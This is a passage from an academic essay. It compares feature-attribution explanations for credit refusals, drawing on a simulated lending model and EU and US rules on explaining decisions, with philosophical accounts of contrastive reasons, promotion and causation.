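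The similar references probably use less credit because of how the samples were formed. Everyone in the passing band has nearly the same total risk, so a person with a serious late payment can get into it only if something else in their record makes up for it, and in this sample low credit use often does. Choosing references who share the applicant's late payments therefore tends to select people with better records in other respects. The total gap stays almost the same because the references all score close to the cutoff, but much of it is attributed to revolving credit instead of delinquency.

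Neither column shows that credit use was harmless for this applicant. Under the simulation's true probabilities, both revolving credit and delinquency indicate a higher risk of default once the rest of the record is known. The −0.07 means only that the broad sample was no better on revolving credit.

The +0.40 for file age looks odd, because the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. It comes from the simulation's built-in rule that a short history lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. Under the true risk formula, the attribution of file age against a single reference r is

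[τ(x) − τ(r)] × [0.6 − 1.7(u(x) + u(r))]

Here u is the share of the credit limit in use, and τ is close to 1 for files much younger than four years and close to 0 for much older ones. The applicant's attribution is −1 × (0.6 − 1.8) = +1.2 when the reference has a very young file and the same 53% credit use. If the reference has an old file, the first bracket is 0, so the attribution is too. If both people used only 10% of their credit, the attribution against the young reference would be −0.26. The +0.40 is an average over old and young files in the broad sample, and it isn't evidence that a long credit history is bad in real lending.

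The broad sample would still create a problem for a notice, because delinquency and file age are the only groups that count against the applicant in that comparison. Revolving credit would be missing even from a list of four reasons. The lender could describe the file-age factor as "length of credit history" without giving a direction, and the applicant would naturally assume that 24 years was too short.

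Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift between delinquency and revolving credit was the largest among cases of this kind. The pattern was similar but milder for the roughly 45 applicants in each run whose leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit. On average, their broad references used 53% of their credit and had 0.61 accounts at least 30 days past due, while their similar references used 38% and had 1.02 such accounts. The 32% also comes from simulated data, so it shows that the choice of references can matter a great deal but is not an estimate of how often real notices would change.

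### A right to contest the decision

European law starts with why the applicant needs an explanation. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

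An Austrian court ruled that the company had not told her enough, and a dispute followed over what it had to disclose. A court-appointed expert proposed that it disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

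The Court of Justice held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it reached. This right is mainly meant to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

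The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

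The suggested information comes from comparing CK's record with a changed version of it, so it needs no reference applicants. The foil is a different decision about the same person. An attribution that compares CK with applicants who passed does not supply this information, so a lender would have to choose which entries to change and by how much, then run the model again.

The Court of Justice's ruling requires a company to explain how it used a person's data, whereas the CFPB's less demanding guidance lets a lender name a factor without describing how it counted. This difference bears on the sign. A bare list of factors would make a refusal hard to contest. An applicant told only "credit use" can check that the lender has the right balance, but cannot argue that the lender compared it with an unsuitable group.

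### One comparison, several, or a named one

A single comparison keeps the notice short and lets a lender treat all its applicants alike. If the lender uses only one, a broad sample of people who narrowly passed is the safer choice. The more closely the references match the applicant on late payments, the smaller the attribution to late payments becomes, so a notice with only one or two reasons could omit the factor that hurt the application most. The broad sample can also omit a factor, as it does with revolving credit for the applicant in the simulation.

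Reporting several comparisons would show which reasons depend on the reference sample. Delinquency counts against that applicant in both samples, but revolving credit does so only in the sample of similar applicants. However, two lists of up to four reasons each would make a long notice, and many applicants would find it hard to understand why the lists differ.

The lender can name the comparison by adding one clause to the notice. It could write, "Compared with people who narrowly qualified despite similar late payments, you were using about twice as much of your credit limit." The applicant can then check the figure for their own credit use, see whether it counted for or against them, and object if the comparison is unsuitable. The American guidance neither requires nor rules out this much detail.

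Even a lender that names its comparison can choose references that suit its purposes. A lender should therefore fix its rule for choosing references before it explains any refusals, and apply the same rule to everyone. Regulators could then examine that rule directly, which they cannot easily do from notices that only name factors.

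## Philosophical accounts of reasons for one option rather than another

A refusal notice can name the people with whom the lender compared the applicant, but in everyday talk about reasons for acting, people often leave the comparison out. A headache is a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but it isn't a reason to read rather than knit, since knitting is just as restful. If someone asks whether the headache is a reason to read, without naming an alternative, the question is hard to answer.

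Contrastivists think all reasons are relative to alternatives, so they regard the question of whether a fact is a reason for an act as incomplete until the alternatives are specified. Justin Snedegar's *Contrastive Reasons* (2017) defends this view at book length. Most philosophers who write about reasons have assumed that a fact can favour an act regardless of the alternatives. They can say that a headache favours reading and knitting equally, and that "rather than" only compares how strongly a fact favours each option.

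### The argument from "rather than"

The argument for contrastivism starts from pairs of sentences like those about the headache. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out that a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one. If the birthday favours baking a chocolate cake, it seems odd that it stops doing so when the alternative is a lemon cake. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that we can't tell whether a fact is a reason for an act until we know what the alternative is.

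Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, finds this too quick, because someone who believes in outright reasons can interpret the sentences in other ways. For example, they might say that the word "reason" has two meanings, only one of them contrastive. A problem for this interpretation is that a sprained ankle can be a reason "to wear your brace, and to lift weights rather than run". Here a single use of "reason" covers both parts, which suggests that it means the same thing in both.

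Comparing the strengths of reasons is a better option. The birthday is a stronger reason for a chocolate cake than for no cake, and an equally strong reason for a chocolate cake and a lemon one, so both of Sinnott-Armstrong's sentences are true. Snedegar objects that "rather than" usually means something like "and not", which doesn't compare strengths. For example, if Bob went to the store rather than to the gym, he went to the store and not to the gym.

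Snedegar then tests two interpretations that keep the usual meaning. If campus is 20 miles away and a commuter does not want to arrive worn out, the distance is a reason to drive rather than bike, and also a reason to bike rather than run.

- If "a reason to A rather than B" means "a reason to A and not a reason to B", the claim about driving implies that the distance is not a reason to bike. The claim about biking implies that it is.
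- If the phrase means "a reason to A and a reason not to B", the distance is both a reason to bike and a reason not to bike.

The first result is a contradiction. The second is not always a problem, because the same fact can be a reason both for and against an act when two aims are involved. In a case from Jonathan Dancy, someone loves talking to attractive people but hates being snubbed, and attractive people tend to snub him. A stranger's good looks are then a reason both to approach and not to. The commuter, however, has only one relevant aim, avoiding exhaustion. Snedegar argues that a single aim cannot make the same fact a reason both for and against the same act, a principle he calls Restricted Exclusivity.

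A contrastivist can accept both claims about the commute. The distance is a reason to bike when the alternatives are biking and running, and a reason not to bike when they are biking and driving. If a speaker doesn't state the alternatives, they depend on the conversation. "You have a reason to buy some milk" suggests juice as the alternative if the speaker stresses "milk", and stealing the milk if the speaker stresses "buy".

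The commuter case is compatible with interpreting "rather than" as a comparison of the strengths of reasons. If the distance counts heavily against running, less against biking and hardly at all against driving, both claims are true. Snedegar's objection to that interpretation depends on how "rather than" works in other sentences, and an opponent could reply that the phrase naturally compares strengths when it is applied to something that comes in degrees. "I prefer cake rather than pie" seems to be an example, although Snedegar takes it to mean that the speaker would choose cake and not pie.

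Snedegar also accepts that an argument about language cannot settle what reasons are. Such an argument is compatible with "shallow" contrastivism, on which the word "reason" is contrastive but facts still favour acts outright, to different degrees. He prefers "deep" contrastivism, on which there is no underlying relation of outright favouring.

A later argument, in Snedegar's (2019) *Deliberation, reasons, and alternatives*, starts from the idea that it must make sense to use a reason as a premise in deciding what to do. Whether it makes sense can depend on the question someone is trying to settle. The headache helps with "reading or clubbing?" but not with "reading or knitting?" An opponent can accept this and still say that the headache favours both quiet activities, and therefore doesn't help to choose between them.

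### Which alternatives count

The set of alternatives need not include everything a person could do. We can ask about reasons to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one even though baking nothing is also possible. Because the set may leave out "not baking", Snedegar cannot define a reason against baking as a reason for not baking, as philosophers often do, and needs a separate definition of a reason against an act.

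Sets of alternatives can also divide the same possibilities more or less finely. In a well-known example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review an important book, but if she accepts the invitation she will probably never write the review. Her procrastination is a reason to decline when the alternatives are "accept" and "decline", but it no longer seems to be one when "accept" is split into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", because accepting and writing would be best.

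One objection is that there must be something a person really has reason to do, whatever alternatives anyone has in mind. Snedegar replies that some reasons may be relative to special sets of alternatives. Moral reasons, for instance, may be relative to a set that covers all the person's options and separates them wherever they differ morally. Such a set would treat saving a drowning child and watching from the shore as separate options, but it would not distinguish between running to the child left foot first and right foot first.

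### How reasons in different sets fit together

If reasons can change with the alternatives, it is unclear what stops them from changing arbitrarily. *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (Snedegar, 2013) illustrates the problem with someone who wants to get fit. The benefits of exercise are a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive. They must then be a reason to jog rather than drive, but contrastivism alone does not guarantee this.

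A diner's high blood pressure raises the same difficulty. If it is a reason to order fish from a menu of fish, pork and beef, it should still be one when the restaurant runs out of pork. If it is a reason against beef, it should still be one when the waiter mentions a salad. Otherwise, a person would have to start deliberating again every time an option appeared or disappeared.

Snedegar's solution relies on the common idea that reasons involve promoting something, such as the satisfaction of a desire or the realisation of a value. He calls whatever is to be promoted an objective. For a set of alternatives Q, his definitions are:

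- A fact is a reason for A out of Q if and only if, for some objective, the fact explains why A promotes it better than every other alternative in Q.
- A fact is a reason against A out of Q if and only if, for some objective, the fact explains why at least one other alternative in Q promotes it better than A.

Each objective ranks the possible acts by how well they promote it. If jogging promotes fitness better than walking, and walking better than driving, then jogging promotes it better than driving. Snedegar assumes that a fact that explains the first two comparisons also explains the third, so it is also a reason to jog rather than drive. Similarly, if fish promotes an objective better than beef, it still does when pork is taken off the menu or salad is added.

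Merging or splitting alternatives also requires assuming that doing "B or C" cannot promote an objective better than both B and C, or worse than both. Under this assumption, if having no holiday left is a reason to go to work rather than either stay home and clean or stay home and watch television, it is also a reason to go to work rather than stay home.

These results depend on keeping the circumstances fixed. Suppose colour A looks brighter than colour B only when colour C is beside them, and someone wants to pick the brightest colour. If C is no longer an option but stays beside A and B, A still looks brighter than B, so the person still has that reason to pick A. Taking C away could remove the reason, but only because it changes the circumstances as well as the alternatives.

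The definitions set a stricter condition for reasons for an act than for reasons against it. Suppose someone wants to travel 15 miles in under an hour and can jog, bike or drive. Biking is more likely to succeed than jogging and less likely than driving. If doing better than one alternative were enough for a reason in favour, the distance would be a reason both for and against biking, relative to the same aim. Restricted Exclusivity forbids this, so Snedegar requires an act to do better than every alternative for there to be a reason in its favour.

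A drawback of this requirement is that ties remove reasons. If A and B both guarantee success and C guarantees failure, the objective gives no reason for A or for B out of all three. Snedegar points out that it still gives a reason for each of them rather than C, and a reason against C alone. He could allow a reason for any act that ties for first place and beats at least one alternative, but then A would have a reason in its favour out of all three options and lose it when C dropped out, which is the kind of instability he wants to rule out.

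### Objections to the role of objectives

Some philosophers doubt that all reasons involve promotion, because respecting a friendship is different from increasing the number of friendships in the world. Snedegar replies that acts can also be ranked by how well they respect a value. For example, going into a burning building to save someone respects human life more than only calling the emergency services, and calling them respects it more than walking past. The same definitions work with this ranking.

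In *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of Snedegar's book, Lillehammer (2017) finds this account incomplete. Even if a ranking can represent every reason, people also need to know how to deliberate. Someone who thinks only about promoting values may overlook genuine reasons, such as those arising from duties to other people.

Lillehammer also asks where the objectives come from. Snedegar leaves open whether they are desires, values or something else. If we can't identify the right objectives without already knowing the relevant alternatives or reasons, the definitions are circular. Lillehammer does not think circularity would make them incoherent, but it would weaken the claim that objectives provide a foundation for reasons.

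Lillehammer cannot see exactly what is at stake in whether we call something a very weak reason or no reason at all. The question becomes pressing in the dispute over promotion, where philosophers disagree about which it is even when they agree on what a person should do.

### What promotion is measured against

On one natural view, an act promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success above some baseline. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder takes the baseline to be the chance of success if the person does nothing. Stephen Finlay proposed in 2006 that it should be the chance if the person does not do the act in question.

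Suppose a patient wants to be free of an infection within a week. A strong drug gives her a 0.9 chance, a weaker drug 0.6 and a harmful home remedy 0.1. If she does nothing, her chance is 0.3, and she can choose only one option. On Schroeder's account, the weaker drug promotes her recovery because 0.6 is greater than 0.3. On Finlay's, it depends on what she would do instead. If she would otherwise take the strong drug with probability q and do nothing with probability 1 − q, the baseline is

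0.9q + 0.3(1 − q)

This equals 0.6 when q is one half. The weaker drug therefore promotes her recovery if she would probably do nothing without it, but not if she would probably take the strong drug.

In *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) give counterexamples to both accounts. In the one against Finlay, Debbie can press one of three buttons. Buttons A and B each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C guarantees that she does not. She presses A, but would otherwise have pressed B. Pressing A makes her no more likely to get what she wants than if she had not pressed it, so by Finlay's test it does not promote her desire. Yet she seems to have a good reason to press it.

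One objection to Schroeder uses the case of Austin, who will get what he wants only if he does nothing. Austin clearly has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't raise his chance of getting it above what it is when he does nothing.

Behrends and DiPaolo suggest that an act might promote a desire without making its satisfaction more likely. In one of their cases, Julie presses a button that satisfies her desire, unaware that someone else would have made sure it was satisfied anyway. They think she still promotes it. Fischer disagrees in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, holding that no one can promote an outcome that is certain whatever they do. An example from Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* supports Fischer's view. Everything a person does may be part of the causal chain that leads to the heat death of the universe, but pacing around a room does not seem to promote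 it.

### New baselines

Eden Lin proposed comparing the chance of success after an act with the chance just before it, which already includes the possibility that the person will do the act. Elson discusses using the equally weighted average of all the options as the baseline instead, but defends using the worst option available. The table applies these proposals to the patient's weaker drug. For Lin's baseline, it assumes an 80% probability of the option named, 10% of the weaker drug and 5% of each other option.

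| Baseline | Chance to beat | Does the weaker drug, at 0.6, promote recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.3 | Yes |
| Not taking it, if she would take the strong drug instead | 0.9 | No |
| Not taking it, if she would do nothing instead | 0.3 | Yes |
| Chance beforehand, if she will probably take the strong drug | 0.80 | No |
| Chance beforehand, if she will probably do nothing | 0.35 | Yes |
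| Average of the four options | 0.475 | Yes |
| Worst option | 0.1 | Yes |

Lin's baseline mixes the patient's chance with the weaker drug and her chance without it. If both baselines use the same probabilities, the drug therefore raises her chance above Lin's baseline exactly when it raises it above Finlay's, unless she is certain to take it. In that case her chance beforehand is already 0.6, so taking the drug does not raise it. Elson objects that a reason should not disappear because someone is certain to act on it.

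Sharadin and Dellsén give another counterexample to Lin in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. Bertie wants to finish a marathon. His chance is 0.95 if he trains regularly, 0.2 if he trains occasionally and 0.001 if he does not train. He has an 88% probability of training regularly, 10% of training occasionally and 2% of not training, so his chance beforehand is about 0.856. Occasional training lowers that chance, so by Lin's test it hinders his goal, although it is far better than no training. Lin knew that his account has results of this kind and accepted them.

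The average baseline has a different weakness, because it depends on how we count the options. If the patient could choose among three brands of the strong drug, each with a chance of 0.9, the average over the six options would rise to about 0.617. The weaker drug would no longer count as promoting her recovery, even though its effects had not changed.

Elson's baseline avoids these problems. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A because she could have pressed C, and Austin promotes his by doing nothing because every other option is worse. But the baseline makes it very easy for a desire to give someone a reason. The patient's wish to recover gives her a reason to do nothing, since the home remedy would be worse. In Elson's example, someone wants to double $10,000 in ten years. The chance is 0.1 if they do nothing, 0.05 if they give half the money away and 0.01 if they give it all away.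 Their wish to double the money is therefore a reason to give half away.

Elson accepts this result and argues that such a reason is real but usually too weak or misleading to mention. He adds that it can matter when the person also has another aim. If they badly want to donate something to their old college, the wish to double their money counts in favour of giving half instead of everything. That is true, but a contrastivist can call this wish a reason to give half rather than all without also calling it a reason to give half.

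On Elson's baseline, one aim can also count both for and against the same act, which violates Restricted Exclusivity. The patient's wish to recover is a reason for the weaker drug, because it is better than the home remedy, and a reason against it, because it is worse than the strong drug. Snedegar considered the same rule and rejected it on these grounds. Elson replies that the main argument for contrastivism has been the failure of fixed baselines, so a fixed baseline that works would remove that argument. This reply weakens Snedegar's argument from promotion but not his argument from "rather than".

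Sharadin and Dellsén instead make promotion itself contrastive. On their view, taking the weaker drug rather than doing nothing promotes recovery, but taking it rather than the strong drug does not. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A rather than C, but not by pressing A rather than B. Snedegar's account has similar implications for reasons. The patient's wish to recover supports only the strong drug out of all four options, but if the pharmacy runs out of it, the same wish supports the weaker one.

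Elson objects that this does not answer the plain question of whether Debbie promotes her desire. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that a plain claim that an act promotes a desire is usually short for a comparison with not doing the act. But in Debbie's case, not pressing A means pressing B, so the plain claim would be false and Finlay's problem would arise again. They can avoid this only if the conversation makes button C the relevant alternative.

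None of these differences affects the patient's decision. All the accounts can rank her options by their chances of success, with the strong drug first. The baseline affects only whether we say that she has some reason to take the weaker drug, and Lillehammer's question about what is at stake has most force here.

Sharadin and Dellsén also doubt that chances are the right measure. They imagine someone who wants none of her desires to be satisfied. This desire cannot be satisfied, because then one of her desires would be. Yet they think she has a reason to take a pill that frustrates many of her other desires, even though it cannot make this one more likely to be satisfied. They therefore measure promotion by expected fit, which multiplies the chance of each outcome by how closely that outcome matches the desire and adds up the results.

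Elson replies that she probably also wants as few of her desires satisfied as possible, which the pill can achieve. He then imagines a driver in Montreal who wants to cross Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific but has only enough fuel to reach Saskatchewan. Driving halfway would bring the world closer to what the driver wants, but it would be pointless.

### Contrast in explanation and causation

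Explanations, like reasons, can depend on alternatives. According to Peter Lipton's difference condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and show that no corresponding event occurred in the history of the case where Q did not happen.

Lipton applies this to paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most people with the disease never develop. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, even though a doctor could not have predicted the paresis from it. But if Doe also had syphilis and did not develop paresis, Jones's syphilis does not explain why Jones rather than Doe developed it. In Smith's case, the missing "corresponding" event is an infection of Smith's own, since Jones's infection could never have been part of Smith's history.

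On this account, syphilis caused Jones's paresis whichever person we compare him with. The foil only determines whether that cause is a good answer to the question. Jonathan Schaffer goes further in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) and makes the contrasts part of causation itself. He replaces the usual relation between cause and effect with a four-place relation, in which event c rather than c* causes event e rather than e*.

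Suppose a gardener gives a plant half the water it needs, and it survives but stays small. It would have died with no water and grown tall with plenty.

| Half the water rather than | caused the plant to be small rather than | True? |
|---|---|---|
| none | dead | Yes |
| plenty | tall | Yes |
| plenty | dead | No |

The last claim is false because the plant would also have survived with plenty of water. The watering and the small plant are the same in all three rows, so the difference lies in the contrasts. Someone who asks only whether the half ration caused the plant to be small has not said which comparison they mean.

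Others accept contrasts in explanation but not in causation between particular events. Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, defends an earlier argument against Schaffer's kind of view. Esteban Céspedes had objected that the argument was circular, that it relied on a false principle, and that it would not count against contrastivism even if the principle were true. Steglich-Petersen finds all three objections unconvincing.

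This dispute affects how much support contrastivists about reasons can draw from theories of explanation. Lillehammer notes that talk about reasons is often talk about explanations, for which contrastive theories are well established, and thinks Snedegar could have made more of the connection. But if Lipton's account is right, an explanation can be contrastive even though the causes it cites are not. So even if reasons are closely linked to explanations, some facts could still favour an act outright, rather than only over a particular alternative.

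### The weight of a reason

Snedegar's definitions determine whether a fact is a reason but not how much it weighs. The economist Itai Sher models this weight formally in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2018). Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains that the model's guiding idea is to measure a fact's weight by how much the value of an act would change if one learned the fact.

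The obvious way to do this is to subtract the act's expected value before learning the fact from its expected value afterwards. But learning that you will win the lottery raises the expected value of everything you might do today, including getting a coffee. It is not a reason to get a coffee. Sher therefore measures the value of an act A compared with an alternative B:

EV(A vs B) = sum over states s of P(s) × [V(A in s) − V(B in s)]

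Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability and V is the value of doing the act in that state. The weight of a fact R is the change that it makes to this comparison:

w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B, given R) − EV(A vs B)

Winning the lottery adds about the same value to getting a coffee as to staying in the office, so it cancels out of the difference in value between the two options.

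Suppose taking an umbrella is better than taking nothing by 10 units if it rains and worse by 2 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is one quarter, the umbrella's expected advantage is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1. Learning that it will rain raises the advantage to 10, so the rain has a weight of 9 in favour of the umbrella rather than nothing. If a raincoat would be as good as the umbrella in either weather, the rain has a weight of 0 in favour of the umbrella rather than the raincoat.

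The value difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the weights add up in the same way. A fact that favours A over B and B over C therefore favours A over C. This consistency comes from the value of each act in each state, which is not contrastive. Snedegar's account also bases consistency on something non-contrastive. Sher also proves that the weights of two reasons add up if learning either one would not change the weight of the other.

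Schwarz's main objection is that the model gives a reason almost no weight when the person is already nearly certain of it. If the probability of rain is already 0.99, the umbrella's expected advantage is 9.88, and learning that it will rain adds only 0.12, although the rain is as good a reason as before. Sher responds by using "deliberative" probabilities, which need not match what the person believes. To make the wrongness of murder a strong reason against it, Sher has to set the deliberative probability that murder is wrong close to zero. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and adds that if we must choose the probabilities to fit our judgements about reasons, the model can't explain those judgements.

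Schwarz also doubts that the lottery problem requires contrastive reasons. Hunger may not be a reason to eat bread rather than pasta, but people also seem to have an ordinary notion on which it simply is a reason to eat bread. For this notion, Schwarz suggests subtracting the value of the fact itself:

w(R, A) = [V(A and R) − V(R)] − V(A)

The bracket measures how much better we expect things to be if a hungry person eats bread than if we know only that the person is hungry. The last term is the value of eating bread when we know nothing about the person's hunger. Winning the lottery again drops out, and the formula includes no alternative act.

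The formula still depends on the alternatives, because V(R) is an average over everything the hungry person might do, including eating pasta or nothing, weighted by probability. The bracketed term therefore shrinks towards zero as the probability that a hungry person will eat bread approaches one, much as there is no promotion on Lin's test when an act is already certain. Schwarz offers the formula only as an idea worth exploring.

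## How far attribution signs behave like contrastive reasons

Attributions and contrastive reasons can both reverse when the comparison changes, so a signed attribution might be a contrastive reason with a number attached. Contrastivists have worked out how reasons should behave when someone swaps or replaces the alternatives, and we can check whether attributions behave the same way.

### Alternative facts and alternative choices

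A headache is a reason to read rather than go clubbing. This sentence compares two activities and doesn't mention an alternative to the headache. A baseline, however, supplies an alternative to the applicant's income, even though the lender is choosing whether to approve or refuse the applicant.

Everyday why-questions use both sorts of contrast, as examples in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) show. "Why is the sky blue rather than red?" contrasts two properties that one object might have, and "Why is a car red, while a bus is yellow?" contrasts two objects. Asking why a lender refused an applicant rather than approving them draws the first sort of contrast, and comparing the applicant with a baseline draws the second.

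Theories of causation have put contrasts in either place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes one view on which c causes e rather than e*, and another on which c rather than c* causes e. Schaffer's four-place relation includes both contrasts, and a full statement of an attribution needs both too:

φi(x, b; A, B) = attribution of feature i to zA − zB, for the case x against the baseline b

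Here zA and zB are the model's scores for options A and B. In words, such a statement might be "Having an income of $50,000 rather than $40,000 raised the score for an ordinary loan by 1 point relative to the score for a secured loan."

Most software explains a single score and leaves out A and B. The baseline b then supplies the alternative to both the input and the score, because completeness makes the attributions explain why the score is f(x) rather than f(b). Snedegar's definitions, by contrast, include alternative options but no alternative to the fact that is the reason.

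A background distribution replaces the single baseline with many alternatives. Schaffer's account also allows for many alternatives. Weber and De Bal, who argue that the account is useful in genetics and physics, quote a version in which each contrast is a set of them. But an attribution averages over the set, so its sign may not show that individual alternatives would give opposite signs.

### Swapping the two sides

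On Snedegar's definitions, when there are only two options, a fact is a reason for A exactly when it is a reason against B. In both cases, the fact must explain why A promotes some objective better than B. The contrast between two of a model's options also changes sign when the options are swapped, since zB − zA = −(zA − zB).

For Baseline Shapley, swapping the case and the baseline reverses every attribution too. Let v(S) be the output when the features in S come from the case and the rest come from the baseline. After the swap, the features in S come from the old baseline and the rest from the old case, so the new value function is

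v′(S) = v(all features not in S)

Now let feature i join S, and let T be the set of all the other features outside S. The change in output is

v′(S with i) − v′(S) = v(T) − v(T with i)

The right-hand side is minus the change that feature i made in the original calculation when it joined T. If there are d features, T has d − |S| − 1 members. Putting that number into the weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! merely exchanges the two factorials, so S and T have the same weight. Every term in the new average is therefore minus a term with equal weight in the old one, and

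φi(b; x) = −φi(x; b)

The proof is shorter for Integrated Gradients. The straight line from x to b passes through the same points as the line from b to x, so swapping x and b leaves the average gradient unchanged. The swap changes the factor multiplying that gradient from xi − bi to bi − xi, which reverses the sign of the attribution.

When we compared the investor who held one share as the price rose by $1 with an investor who held none as the price fell by $3, the first investor's shareholding got an attribution of −1. If we explain the second investor against the first, having no shares gets +1.

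Some simpler methods lack this property. One replaces a single feature of the case with the baseline's value and measures how much the output falls. Taking the share from the first investor reduces the profit from $1 to $0, so holding a share gets +1. Giving a share to the second investor reduces the profit from $0 to −$3, so holding no share gets +3. Both signs are positive, which makes sense because the price rose for the first investor and fell for the second. This method evaluates each holding only at its owner's price change. Baseline Shapley averages over both price changes, so its two answers are mirror images, but neither describes one investor's actual situation.

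### A cycle of plus signs

Snedegar holds that a fact that favours A over B and B over C must also favour A over C, as in the example of jogging, walking and driving. Attributions against baselines do not always meet this requirement.

Take three investors, whose profit is again the number of shares times the change in price.

| Investor | Shares | Price change | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −$1 | −$2 |
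| r | 1 | +$3 | +$3 |
| s | 0 | −$1 | $0 |

The attribution of the shareholding is half the difference in shares times the sum of the two price changes.

| Comparison | Attribution of shareholding | Attribution of price change | Difference in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against r | ½(2 − 1)(−1 + 3) = +1 | −6 | −5 |
| r against s | ½(1 − 0)(3 − 1) = +1 | +2 | +3 |
| s against x | ½(0 − 2)(−1 − 1) = +2 | 0 | +2 |
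| Sum | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Two shares get a positive attribution when compared with one, one share does when compared with zero, and zero shares do when compared with two. Integrated Gradients produces the same cycle because it has the same formula for a product of two features.

The attributions of a single feature need not add up to zero around the circle, even though the differences in profit must. For this model, the sum of the shareholding's attributions equals the area of the triangle formed by plotting the three investors on a graph of shares against price change. The triangle has a base of 2 and a height of 4, so the sum is 4. It would be zero only if the three points lay on a straight line.

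Some models cannot produce such a cycle. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the attribution of feature i is gi(xi) − gi(bi). These differences sum to zero around a cycle, as the profits do, so they cannot all be positive. A cycle is also impossible if raising the feature never lowers the output. A plus sign then requires the case to have more of the feature than the baseline, and three people in a circle cannot each have more than the next. The constraints that Nair and colleagues recommend for credit models therefore prevent cycles for the features they cover.

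Contrasts between options cannot form a cycle either, as long as they are differences between ordinary attributions for the same case and baseline. Yin and colleagues use this to save computing time. Comparing every pair of 12 treatments for a patient in both directions requires 132 contrasts. Because the contrasts add up, software can calculate just 11, for neighbouring treatments in a list, and get the rest by arithmetic. The same shortcut would fail for baselines. Adding the shareholding's attributions for x against r and r against s gives +2, but the correct attribution for x against s is −2.

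### Whether a contrastivist could accept the cycle

Snedegar's requirement applies only if the circumstances stay the same, and here they do not. The comparison of x with r averages over a price that fell by $1 and a price that rose by $3. The comparison of s with x uses a price that fell by $1 for both. If the price falls by $1 throughout, zero shares are better than one, and one is better than two. If it rises by $3 throughout, the order is reversed. Neither ranking contains a cycle. A contrastivist can therefore accept the three signs as answers to three different questions, but would reject "two shares rather than one" as a full description of any of them.

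This reply is less convincing if x, r and s are three positions a fund could take, each in a different company's shares. The price change is then part of each option instead of a circumstance around it. Ranked by profit, r comes first, s second and x last. On Snedegar's definitions, the aim of making a profit provides no reason for x rather than r, since a fact can explain why x earns more than r only if x does earn more. Yet the shareholding gets an attribution of +1 when x is compared with r.

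This shows a more general mismatch. On Snedegar's account, if there are two options and one objective, all the reasons the objective provides must favour the same option. But the attributions for a single output usually include both positive and negative ones. To match them, the account would need several objectives, perhaps one for each feature. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each function ranks the cases on its feature, as an objective would. When features interact, there is no separate ranking of the cases by shareholding, and a cycle is possible.

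Sher's model of weight is closer to attributions in one respect, because facts can have opposite weights under a single measure of value. But those weights add up from one pair of options to the next, so they cannot form a cycle.

A contrastivist could also try to defend the cycle by making objectives depend on the alternatives. Lillehammer reports that Snedegar considers this option, without settling it, in a book chapter on how there could be more reason for A than B, for B than C, and for C than A. This defence would not help here, because the objective is profit in every comparison and profit ranks the three positions consistently.

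### When other facts reverse the sign

A reason can also change direction while the alternatives stay the same. Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can count against an act in one context and for it in another, a view known as holism about reasons. In an example from Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, the fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but may count in favour of making it during a bluffing game. The alternative can be silence in both cases, so the change comes from the game.

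Lechler's *Particularists' Reasons for Action* discusses a notation that combines a feature's direction and weight into a single number, which depends on the circumstances. An attribution also depends on the circumstances, but it depends on the baseline as well. The share example shows the effect of the baseline separately from that of the circumstances.

| Case | Baseline | Attribution of shareholding | What differs from the first row |
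|---|---|---|---|
| 1 share, price up $1 | No shares, price unchanged | +½ | |
| 1 share, price down $1 | No shares, price unchanged | −½ | The case's price change |
| 1 share, price up $1 | 2 shares, price unchanged | −½ | The baseline's shareholding |
| 1 share, price up $1 | No shares, price down $3 | −1 | The baseline's price change |

The second row is an example of holism, because another fact about the case reverses what the share contributes. The third row has a different contrast, one share rather than two. The last row compares the same shares as the first, but the sign reverses because the baseline includes a falling price. That is closer to holism than to contrastivism, even though only the baseline has changed. The formula depends on the case's and the baseline's price changes only through their sum, so a fall has the same effect on this attribution whichever investor it happened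 to.

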